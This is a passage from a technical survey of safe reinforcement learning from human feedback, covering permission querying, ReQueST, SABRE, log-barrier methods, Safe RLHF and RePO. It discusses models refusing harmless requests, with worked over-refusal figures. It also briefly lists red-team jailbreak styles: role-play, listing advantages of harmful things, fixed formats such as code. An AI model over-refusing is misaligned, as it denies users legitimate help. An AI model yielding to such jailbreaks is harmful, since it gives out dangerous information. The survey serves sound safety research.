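For TraCeS, leaving out the early labels hardly changed the final cost but lowered the return by 2% to 18%. Early labels therefore seem to help mainly by letting the policy learn its task sooner, while labels given during training keep it within the limit.

As with reward models, new labels mainly correct mistakes about behaviour that the policy tries. Chirra and colleagues suggest that collecting labels in rounds therefore corrects a cost model's underestimates of hazards more readily than its needless caution about harmless places, such as the robot's doorway. Keeping old labels prevents some of this caution. When they kept only about the last two rounds of labels, the policies became too conservative.

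For a robot that can explore, the evidence favours collecting a large batch of labels before training and a smaller number on what the policy then does. Li and colleagues used a nine-to-one ratio and didn't test others. A cost model trained in advance should also prevent some violations early in training, when an untrained one can't yet steer the robot away from anything unsafe, but this can't be confirmed from the table, which gives costs only for the finished policies.

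## Asking without causing harm

The cost models in the previous section learn mostly from actions the agent has already taken, so an "unsafe" label usually comes from a real violation. Safe exploration means learning which actions are dangerous without taking them.

The hospital robot could ask for permission before it acts, or show people imagined instead of real behaviour. It could also keep to actions that are certainly safe and ask about the others without trying them, or change its policy so cautiously that it never crosses the limit. Each approach avoids violations by relying on knowledge the designer must have before training starts.

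### Asking for permission

A robot that knows how its building works can plan a route before it moves and ask about anything on the way that might bother someone. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) studies this for side effects such as dirtying a carpet or moving a box. The robot knows that it may change some things and must never change others, and it treats anything it is unsure about as forbidden until a person says otherwise. It aims to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe route or proves that none exists.

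Here is their worked example, adapted to a hospital. Two routes lead to the ward, and both go through a storeroom door. After the door, one route requires moving a linen trolley and the other a stack of chairs. The probability that the staff allow each action is 0.5 for using the door and 0.6 for moving either the trolley or the chairs, and the three permissions are independent.

If the robot sends all its questions in one batch, it has to ask 3.

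A plausible rule for asking one at a time is to take the route most likely to be allowed and ask about its likeliest item first. The two routes are equally likely, so suppose the robot starts with the trolley. If the answer is yes, it asks about the door, and that settles the matter after 2 questions. If the answer is no, it asks about the chairs. A second no closes both routes after 2 questions, while a yes means it still has to ask about the door, for a total of 3. The average is

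$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 3) = 2.24.$$

The best order starts with the door. A no ends the search after 1 question, because both routes need the door. After a yes, the robot asks about the trolley, and it asks about the chairs only if it may not move the trolley:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 3) = 1.7.$$

A compromise would be to ask about the door first and, if the answer is yes, ask about the other two together. This averages two questions and takes at most two rounds.

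Finding the best order takes too much computation when there are many items, so Zhang and colleagues score each possible question by how much progress it should make. A yes removes obstacles, and a no closes routes. An obstacle is a set of items that would block every route if the staff forbade all of them. In the example, the door is one obstacle, and the trolley and chairs together are another. An item's score is the probability of a yes times the share of obstacles it would remove, plus the probability of a no times the share of routes it would close. The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.75, and the trolley scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2, or 0.5, so the robot correctly starts with the door.

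This score can lead to a poor order of questions when a safe route is unlikely to exist. If the probabilities were 0.9 for the door and 0.1 for each of the others, the score would still put the door first, and the search would take 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the trolley takes 2.09, because two refusals usually end the search. A second, slower score estimates how likely a safe route is and gets this case right. In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, using either score took nearly as few questions as the best possible order. Calculating the best order took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets.

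*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), an earlier paper by the same team, does choose its questions as a batch. It assumes that the robot already knows one safe route and may interrupt the person once, with up to $k$ questions, to find a better one. For each possible batch, the program calculates the most return the robot could lose by asking it instead of another batch of the same size. It then picks the batch with the smallest such loss.

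Suppose the robot's detour is known to be safe and has a return of 7, while the route past the trolley would return 9 and the route past the chairs 8. Asking one question is useless, because each of these two routes needs two permissions. If the robot asks about the door and the trolley, it could lose at most 1 point compared with the best route the staff would allow, which happens if they would allow the door and the chairs but not the trolley. Asking about either of the other pairs could lose 2. Judging each question separately would not identify the best pair, because permission for one item has no value without permission for another.

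Once the 2020 method has found a safe route, the 2018 method can look for a better one.

Both require a complete model of how actions change the world and a list of everything the staff might mind, in terms that the staff and the robot both understand. The robot treats anything missing from the list as harmless, so it will never ask about it.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

A robot without a complete model can learn one from recordings and use it to invent behaviour for people to judge. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their version of this ReQueST. It has five steps:

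1. Record trajectories without any feedback, and train a dynamics model that predicts what follows each action.
2. Use it to construct four imagined trajectories: the one on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, the one with the highest predicted reward, the one with the lowest, and the one least like anything people have already labelled.
3. Ask the evaluator to label each step "good", "unsafe" or "neutral", and retrain the reward models.
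4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the evaluator is satisfied with the reward models' predictions.
5. Let the agent act in the real world, using the dynamics model and the reward models to plan ahead.

Asking about the trajectory with the highest predicted reward exposes mistakes like the waiting-room route before the robot has driven it. Asking about the one with the lowest predicted reward provides examples of dangerous behavior, which are rare in ordinary recordings. In a car-racing game, leaving out these low-reward queries hurt performance more than leaving out any other kind.

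To construct a query, the program searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how well it fits one of the four descriptions and $p$ is its probability under the learned model. A large $\lambda$ keeps the trajectory realistic. With $\lambda = 0$, the program can show situations that the agent would hardly ever reach, but people may not be able to make sense of them.

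Reddy and colleagues measured crash rates on a two-dimensional map with a goal and a trap. The agent started in a corner far from the trap during training and in the opposite corner, close to the trap, during testing. Agents that had asked for feedback only on real trajectories from the training corner fell into the trap in 75% of test episodes, because those trajectories rarely included it. The ReQueST agents never fell in. The results are averages over three seeds, and the evaluator was simulated.

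The task strongly favoured ReQueST. The team wrote the dynamics model for this map by hand, and with $\lambda = 0$ a query could place the agent anywhere, including inside the trap. When the test began in the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives and sometimes did worse. The other agents rarely entered the trap during training, so the experiment shows that they crashed more afterwards, but it doesn't show that collecting their labels caused more crashes. The random behaviour recorded in step 1 of the method may also be unsafe.

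*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random behaviour with recordings of people and the simulated evaluator with human evaluators. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena through a camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. To provide data for the dynamics model, twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to avoid the edge. For the reward model, people watched short clips generated by the dynamics model and drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was. They drew 700 curves in 10 hours, so about 94% of the human time went into the dynamics model.

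In arenas of different sizes, this method caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, even though the standard agent trained on the true reward. Most of the remaining falls happened while the contractors were exploring. The agent collected two of the three apples on average.

The team also retrained the whole system without any recording that contained a fall, and the agent's safety after training did not change significantly. Evaluators had been told to give negative scores near the edge, so the reward model could learn to penalize being there without an example of a fall. Learning this way would be harder for a hazard with no visible warning.

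ReQueST also keeps people waiting while it computes each new query. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), each clip of a car-racing game took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to compute, so the 75 clips behind one of the paper's best ReQueST models took about four hours.

The paper's own method, DROPJ, collects all its clips at once. A person drives the car inside the learned simulator for 10 episodes of about 30 seconds each, deliberately including some dangerous driving. The program then takes pairs of clips from these drives. The evaluator says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better.

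The safety answers, which the paper calls justifications, change the reward model's targets. If only one clip is safe, the target probability of preferring it is 1. If both are safe, the target for the better one is 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model meets a target of 0.75 when the better clip's total reward is higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. No finite difference fully meets a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart. If both clips are unsafe, the target is 0.5. The model learns nothing about which was worse, so a clip with one step on the grass counts the same as a clip with twenty.

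Kazantzidis and colleagues also ran a version that used the human-driven clips with ReQueST's simple labels, to separate the effect of the clips from that of the questions. This version had a somewhat higher return than ReQueST (p = 0.06) and spent about the same share of steps on the grass. Its best model used 2,205 labels, compared with 3,675 for ReQueST's. This is one of the few direct comparisons between asking once and asking in rounds, and the single batch did at least as well. But the batch was unusually good, because a person who understood the task chose its clips.

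Adding justifications to comparisons significantly reduced driving on the grass and took only about half a second more per query. The car also drove more slowly, and its return was significantly lower than with comparisons that allowed ties. These tests compare ten drives by the best model of each kind, so they don't show how much the result would vary with new answers. But when a second person answered the same questions, they disagreed with the first on only 2% of those that involved danger, and the car trained on their answers never touched the grass.

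Wrong answers about pairs that included an unsafe clip did much more damage than other wrong answers. The car still drove safely when the team corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. For pairs with an unsafe clip, the car tolerated up to 10% corrupted answers and failed above 15%.

Kazantzidis and colleagues describe training as completely safe because it takes place inside a learned simulator, but they built that simulator from 600 recorded episodes of real driving. They recommend that such recordings include past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers, and for a hospital robot somebody would have to stage those accidents.

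### Labelling only where safety is in doubt

An agent can also learn in the real world if it asks about an action before taking it. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that does this with yes-or-no labels on single actions. The agent starts with one policy known to be safe, such as standing still, and a set of candidate safety rules that includes the correct one. Each label eliminates the candidates that are inconsistent with it. The agent may take an action only if it is safe under every remaining candidate.

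Suppose the hospital robot must keep a minimum distance when passing a patient, but nobody has told it what that distance is. Staff have labelled passing at 2 metres "safe" and passing at half a metre "unsafe", so the robot can pass at 2 metres or more without asking. The candidate rules give different answers for the distances in between, so the robot waits at a safe distance and later asks whether it could have passed at 1.2 metres. If the answer is yes, it never needs to ask about 1.5 metres.

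The full procedure is:

1. Find the policies that are safe according to every remaining candidate.
2. Ignore the task for now, and reward the agent for reaching states in which the candidates disagree about some action. Train it using only policies from step 1.
3. Run the trained policy for a number of episodes, then ask for a label on every disputed action in the states it reached.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then return to step 1 with the larger set of safe policies.
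5. After enough repetitions, train on the real reward, again using only policies known to be safe.

Without step 2, an agent that only pursued its task might rarely visit the states where a label would be useful. Bennett and colleagues prove that SABRE never takes an unsafe action if its assumptions hold, and that with high probability its final policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return a safe policy can achieve.

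The number of labels is at most on the order of

$$A\, H^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)\, \log(1/\delta)\, d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{VC},$$

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Here $A$ is the number of actions, $H$ is the length of an episode and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The last three terms measure the complexity of the environment and of the candidate rules. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is only logarithmic because each batch of labels roughly halves the chance that the policy which collected it will meet a disputed state again. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore about doubles the number of labels, while the number of episodes grows at least tenfold.

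In a small simulated test with episodes of five steps, SABRE took no unsafe actions in any of five runs and reached a nearly optimal return. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. An ordinary algorithm reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions while learning.

In that test, the candidate rules were linear functions of known features, and the correct rule was one of them. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the safety guarantee fails if the correct rule is missing. A single wrong label also breaks the guarantee, because it permanently eliminates the correct rule. A designer could make a missing rule less likely by allowing every rule that a large neural network can represent, but some of those rules would probably disagree about almost any unlabeled action, and the robot would hardly ever leave its starting point.

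### Keeping every policy inside the limit

SABRE can't help when the limit applies to an average, such as two forbidden steps per trip, because no single action is then unsafe in itself. The ordinary Lagrangian method handles such limits but often crosses them during training. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a log barrier, a term that makes the policy's score fall without limit as it approaches the boundary. If $m_i(\pi)$ is the margin by which policy $\pi$ satisfies constraint $i$, training maximises

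$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \sum_i \log m_i(\pi),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the barrier.

Suppose the hospital robot takes the shortcut on a share $p$ of its trips and the detour on the rest. Its return is $7 + 2p$ and its average cost is $1 + 5p$, so its margin below the limit of 2 is $1 - 5p$. The best policy is still to take the shortcut on 20% of trips, which leaves no margin. With $\eta = 0.05$, the barrier method settles at 17.5%, which gives a return of 7.35 instead of 7.4 and an average cost of 1.875. If the robot starts with the detour on every trip and approaches this policy in small enough steps, it never exceeds the limit.

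The method needs three kinds of answer, each of them one bit. Evaluators say whether a single trajectory satisfies a given constraint, which of two trajectories does the task better, and which of two is safer with respect to each constraint. Every round of training uses them as follows:

1. Run the current policy and ask many evaluators whether each trajectory is safe. The share of "safe" answers gives an estimate of the margin. For example, 73% corresponds to a margin of 1 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Subtract an allowance for error, so that the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.
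2. Change the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions, and run each altered policy with the same random numbers as the original. Ask evaluators to compare the results.
3. Use the comparisons to estimate how return and safety change in each direction, and combine these estimates into one update. Constraints with small margins count for more.
4. Make the update small enough that no margin shrinks by more than half.

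The method is called zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient. "Zeroth-order" means that it estimates the slope by comparing nearby policies, without calculating a derivative. Step 2 uses the same random numbers for both trajectories so that they stay identical until the policies choose different actions, which removes much of the noise.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy, including the altered ones, stays within the limits. They assume that the starting policy has some margin and that evaluators' answers follow a known formula. They also need to know how fast safety can change as the parameters change, and they assume that near any boundary, some direction leads away from it.

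They tested the method on the six-state artificial problem from the first section. In ten runs of 2,000 rounds at each of two noise levels, no policy broke a constraint. The final policy achieved about 60% of the possible improvement in return over its starting point with the less noisy answers, and about 35% with the noisier ones. The Lagrangian method achieved 94% and 87%, but it often broke constraints, as described in the first section.

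On a language model with eight adjustable parameters, the barrier method raised a helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 without any measured violation. The Lagrangian method reached 2.94, or 2.86 counting only its safe policies. The barrier method's lowest estimated margin was only 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05 on each estimate. The lowest of 900 estimates could easily be that small by chance if the true margin stayed near 0.17, where it settled.

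The simulations also relied on information that a hospital would not have. Chen and colleagues set the bound on how sharply safety can change after measuring it in the simulation. The simulation could also replay a trip with the same people in the same places, which a real robot can't do. On the artificial problem, using separate random numbers caused no violations, but the final return was a little lower.

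The largest obstacle is the number of answers. For an error of $\varepsilon$ and a policy with $d$ parameters, the bound on the number of queries grows as

$$\varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\,\varepsilon^{-7},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first term is 100 million. It comes from about 100 rounds, each with 10,000 trajectories, and 100 evaluators for each trajectory. The margins need this much precision because the update divides by them, so a small error in a small margin has a large effect.

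The paper calls the first term the leading one because it grows faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. But at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second term is larger for any policy with two or more parameters. With eight parameters, the second term is about 330 billion, and the first term exceeds it only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00003.

The experiments used fewer answers than these figures suggest, but still far more than people could give. Judging by the batch sizes, each run on the six-state problem used about 41 million judgments with the noisier answers and 1.3 billion with the less noisy ones. At 4 seconds each, even 41 million would take one person about five years without a break.

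### What each method has to know in advance

| Method | What the designer needs at the start | What stays safe if the assumptions hold | Human answers in the experiments or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission questions | A full model of the environment and a complete list of possible side effects | Every action | 1.7 on average, for three side effects |
| Imagined behaviour | Recordings that cover the environment, including its dangerous parts | No new real behaviour while people answer, but no guarantee afterwards | 10 hours of drawing curves, or about an hour of comparisons |
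| SABRE | A safe fallback policy, candidate rules that include the correct one, and labels without errors | Every action | Labels on 0.2% of the state-action pairs encountered |
| Log barrier | A safe starting policy, a known formula for people's answers, and a bound on how fast safety can change | The average cost of every policy, with high probability | 41 million to 1.3 billion judgments |

"Safe" has a weaker meaning in the last row, because the limit applies only to the average. The log-barrier robot in the example still takes the shortcut on more than one trip in six. If even one such trip is unacceptable, only permission questions and SABRE offer a suitable guarantee.

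Both of those guarantees require error-free answers, and people make mistakes. The log barrier method allows for noisy answers, but only if the noise follows the assumed formula, and it needs a huge number of them. Of the methods covered here, only those based on imagined behaviour have been tested with people answering, and they don't guarantee anything about what the agent does once it leaves the learned simulator.

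For a hospital robot, the most practical start is probably to have staff drive it safely around the building, train a simulator on the recordings, and ask people about simulated trips. Before its first real trip, the robot could ask permission to disturb any doors or equipment on its planned route. Staging a few controlled accidents would improve the simulator and be much safer than letting an untrained robot have accidents on its own.

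## Reducing harmful answers from language models

A language model can write a harmful answer during training without hurting anyone, except perhaps the evaluator who reads it. Developers can therefore label real violations with few of the precautions that a hospital robot requires. Training is still difficult because the most harmful answer to a request is often also the most helpful. If someone asks how to break into a car, clear instructions are both more useful and more dangerous than a refusal.

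### Two comparisons and a safety label

An evaluator who has to pick the better answer overall must decide how much harm a useful answer may do, and people decide this differently. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore split the question. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small and old by today's standards, but later methods still build on their approach. Evaluators had three jobs:

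- Check each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, theft and self-harm, and label it "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of them.
- Compare answers to the same prompt for helpfulness, ignoring harm.
- Compare the same answers for harmlessness, ignoring helpfulness.

Evaluators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers checked a tenth of the answers themselves and agreed with at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones.

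The helpfulness comparisons train the reward model. The cost model trains on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together. Let $C(y)$ be the predicted cost of answer $y$, let $s$ be +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $y_1$ is the more harmful of two answers, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(s_1 C(y_1)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(s_2 C(y_2)\bigr).$$

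Suppose both answers are unsafe. Costs of 3 and 1 fit the comparison exactly as well as costs of −1 and −3, because the difference is the same. The last two terms add 0.36 to the loss for the positive costs and 4.36 for the negative ones, so training pushes both costs above zero. Zero then marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, which gives the Lagrangian method a limit to enforce.

When Dai and colleagues left out the label terms, the cost model correctly classified only 55.4% of answers as safe or unsafe, hardly better than guessing, compared with 95.6% for the full version. Its accuracy on the comparisons also fell, from 74.5% to 69.5%. Training against a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier, which used only the labels, reduced harm much less than training against the full cost model.

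### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues collected labels in three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote three to six answers to every prompt, evaluators judged them, and the team trained new reward and cost models and then the language model. Each round started from the previous round's model, which let over-optimisation persist in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

After one round, the model handled most of the original prompts safely, so researchers began red-teaming, which means writing new prompts to provoke failures. They found that the model sometimes refused a request and then gave the dangerous information while explaining its refusal. They also provoked failures by asking the model to play a role, list the advantages of something harmful, or answer in a fixed format such as a computer program.

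| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety prompts already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety prompts not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Labelled pairs of answers | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs in which both answers were unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Limit on the average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
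| Weight on imitating Alpaca's original training data | 8 | 2 | 1 |

On a separate set of test prompts, evaluators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. People also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness, which on the chess scale means winning about 89% of comparisons between the two. For harmlessness, it gained 238 points, which means winning about 80%.

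According to the reward and cost models that the team trained on all three rounds of data, the first two rounds mostly reduced harm, and the third mostly raised helpfulness while keeping answers safe. The Lagrangian method should favor helpfulness in this way once the average cost is within the limit.

### What the three rounds show

The number of labelled pairs hardly changed from round to round, so the later improvement didn't come from larger batches. But the prompts became harder, the answers came from a safer model, and the cost limit tightened. The model also trained for longer and was allowed to move further from its original training data. The results show that the whole procedure works, but not how much of the improvement came from collecting feedback in rounds.

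Like Wolf and colleagues, Dai and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained on the same number of answers from a single batch, here about 95,000 pairs. They could also have retrained the original Alpaca once, using the reward and cost models fitted to all the data, but did not because they needed the intermediate models for red-teaming. This retraining would not have been a true one-shot scheme, but it would have shown whether the successive rounds of training mattered once the labels existed.

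Red-teaming was also a way to choose informative queries. In the first round, about 51% of the answers in the labelled pairs were unsafe, so a safety label carried nearly one bit of information. By the third round, only 11.5% were unsafe, and a label carried about 0.51 bits. Without the new prompts, a label would probably have carried even less. Red-team prompts made up only 11% of that round, while nearly half of its prompts were safety questions that the model had already solved. Some of these are useful for checking that the model doesn't get worse, but the team didn't test whether fewer would be enough.

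The changing mix also makes the cost models' accuracy hard to interpret. It was 95.6% in the first round and 85.9% in the third. If the third round's test set had the same mix as its labelled pairs, classifying every answer as safe would have been 88.5% accurate.

The final rate of 2.45% probably understates how often a determined attacker could get harmful answers. The test included some red-team prompts, but the researchers had written them to defeat earlier versions of the model.

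The clearest evidence concerns whether annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately or give one overall preference. Dai and colleagues also collected overall preferences for the first round's answers and trained a model on them with ordinary RLHF. The model became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes a larger dataset of this kind, reports better results on both measures with separate preferences than with combined ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the labels, because the models trained on separate preferences were also trained under a safety constraint.

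Dai and colleagues compared the Lagrangian method with fixed penalties for harm at seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less put too little emphasis on avoiding harm, and weights of 5 or more put too little on helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than the Lagrangian method, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Safe on average, unsafe on some prompts

Ideally, every answer to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues start from this requirement but replace it with a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe.

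Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use two prompts to show the weakness of limiting a model's average cost. If its answers have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation.

Tightening the limit to −3, as Dai and colleagues did, would rule out this pair of answers. But the model could meet the new limit by making its safe answer more cautious, lowering that answer's cost to −11, without changing the unsafe one. A limit on the average cost therefore encourages the model to be too cautious on easy prompts, which allows it to give harmful answers to difficult ones.

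Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), Peng and colleagues' alternative, replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$. The safe answer now counts as 0 and the unsafe one as 5, so the average violation is 2.5 however cautious the safe answer becomes. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. Answers with a cost of zero or less train the model on helpfulness alone.
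3. For the others, the training signal is the reward part minus $\lambda$ times the cost part, divided by $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda = 4$, harm counts four times as much as helpfulness.
4. The penalty $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the average violation, up to a fixed maximum.

In RePO, $\lambda$ rises as long as there are violations, until it reaches its maximum. It never falls, whereas in the ordinary Lagrangian method it falls when the average cost is below the limit. Peng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of RePO, with no maximum on $\lambda$, is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe.

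The tests of RePO used Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2, a newer model with 3 billion parameters. SACPO, one of the alternatives, is a form of direct preference optimisation that trains on safety and helpfulness one after the other. A cost below zero is within the limit.

| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
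| Alpaca, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama, before safety training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

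Safe RLHF brought Llama's average cost almost 7 points below the limit, yet the cost model still classified 23% of the answers as unsafe. This is an example of safety compensation, where very safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average. RePO reduced the unsafe share to under 9%.

The Llama comparison is fairer because Peng and colleagues trained all three versions themselves, whereas for Alpaca they used models that the other teams had already published. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, though a difference of 15 percentage points is unlikely to be chance alone. RePO is meant to make every answer safe, but GPT-4 still classified more than a quarter of its answers as unsafe.

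Limiting the cost of every answer also relies more on the cost model's accuracy than limiting the average cost, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. If the cost model wrongly scores a harmless answer above zero, RePO penalizes that answer every time it appears.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request is useless, but it would get a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful prompts. To detect this problem, experimenters must also measure the over-refusal rate, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests.

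Suppose two chatbots each receive 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. One gives 10 harmful answers and refuses 9 harmless requests, while the other gives 2 harmful answers and refuses 90 harmless requests. The second chatbot gives 8 fewer harmful answers but refuses 81 more harmless requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the 8 answers would have been, and a developer can't judge it without counting both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

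Neither Dai and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues include an over-refusal rate in their main results. Both report helpfulness, but a correct refusal of a harmful prompt scores badly on that measure because it doesn't do what the user asked. Safe RLHF's lower helpfulness in the table might therefore reflect more correct refusals, more unnecessary ones, or worse answers.

It can be hard to tell a justified refusal from an over-refusal. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a red-team prompt asked for the advantages of restricting access to education. The model from the second round listed some, which the team counted as a successful attack, and the final model refused. But a student preparing for a debate might have a good reason to ask, and would count the refusal as a failure. An over-refusal test therefore needs its own labels, from people who decide which requests deserve an answer before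 they see the model's response.

Both methods partly guard against over-refusal. More than a quarter of the prompts in each round of Safe RLHF were unrelated to safety, so the model kept training on ordinary answers. RePO does not reward making a safe answer more cautious. Even so, its average cost on Alpaca was lower than Safe RLHF's, so there is no sign that its safe answers became less cautious.

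### Learning without a reward or cost model

Errors in the learned models affect all these methods. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) avoids learned models by asking the evaluators again in every training round. "Primal-dual" means the algorithm alternates between adjusting the policy and the penalty $\lambda$, as the Lagrangian method does.

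For every state and action, the algorithm runs one trajectory that starts with that action and another in which the policy chooses the first action. It asks $M$ evaluators which trajectory is more helpful and which is more harmless. If a share $p$ prefer the trajectory that starts with the given action, the estimated difference in value is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ under the Bradley-Terry formula. The average over repeated pairs gives the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's usual choice. The algorithm makes an action more likely if its helpfulness advantage plus $\lambda$ times its harmlessness advantage is positive.

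Evaluators also say whether single trajectories are harmless. The algorithm converts their answers into an estimate of the safety margin in the same way, and raises $\lambda$ if the margin is negative.

After $T$ rounds with trajectories of length $H$, the average shortfall in return and the average breach of the safety limit are both at most on the order of

$$1/\sqrt{T} \;+\; L\sqrt{(\log M)/M} \;+\; \gamma^H/(1-\gamma).$$

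The first term shrinks with more training and the last with longer trajectories. The middle term is the error from asking a limited number of people, where $L$ is a constant that depends on how sharply their answers respond to differences in value. The square root in this term falls only from 0.42 with 16 evaluators to 0.25 with 64 and 0.15 with 256. For the middle term to shrink as fast as the first, $M$ must grow slightly faster than $T$. Halving the total error therefore takes four times as many rounds and more than four times as many evaluators for each question.

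The guarantee also allows safety compensation, in which very safe answers to some prompts can offset unsafe answers to others, and an unusually cautious policy in one round can offset an unsafe policy in another. The log-barrier method in the previous section, by contrast, keeps every policy within the limit.

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated problem with 10 states and 4 actions, not on a language model. Increasing the number of evaluators, $M$, from 16 to 64 clearly improved the return, and going to 256 added almost nothing. The number of evaluators made little difference to safety. The problem has only 40 combinations of state and action, with two comparisons for each, but with 64 evaluators and one repetition, a single round takes about 5,200 judgments, or nearly six hours at 4 seconds each. A language model has far too many possible states for this method to work.

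A second version compares the current policy with a slightly altered one, so it doesn't need feedback on every state and action. It learned more slowly and needed more evaluators per question, and its bound worsens with the number of states and actions. In both versions, the simulated evaluators followed the formula that the algorithm uses to interpret their answers.

### Replacing human labels with model judgments

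Researchers can instead reuse old human labels by training a model on them. Peng and colleagues trained RePO with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had published. The cost model was trained on human labels of Alpaca's answers, and Peng and colleagues used it to score Llama's answers, which no human had evaluated. They used GPT-4 as an outside check.

The results suggest that the labels carried over reasonably well. RePO raised the share of Llama's answers that GPT-4 judged safe from 22.0% to 68.6%, so the improvement wasn't limited to the scores the model had trained on. GPT-4 was always stricter than the cost model, perhaps partly because it judged mostly different prompts. Before safety training, the two differed by about 20 percentage points for both starting models. The gap was 39 points for Alpaca and 31 for Llama after Safe RLHF, and 24 and 23 after RePO. Over-optimisation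 against the cost model would widen the gap, but the change in prompts makes it hard to confirm that this was the cause.

Dai and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge the same models. Both sets of judgments showed large improvements, but the gain in helpfulness was 364 Elo points with human judges and 245 with GPT-4. The gain in harmlessness was 238 points with human judges and 268 with GPT-4. A model judge therefore seems good enough to show whether training helped, but less reliable for measuring a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

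Developers can also reuse a cost model without retraining the language model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) have an unchanged language model write several answers to each prompt. A program then returns the answer with the highest value of $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the predicted reward and $c$ the predicted cost. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer with a reward of 4 and a cost of 6 scores 1, while one with a reward of 2 and a cost of −4 scores 4.

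Raising $\lambda$ never increases the expected cost, so the program can find the right value by binary search on a small set of prompts. The existing models score these, so no person has to label them. If the developer later wants a stricter limit, the program only has to repeat the search. However, the language model has to write several answers for every one that a user sees, and it can't return a safe answer if none of them is safe.

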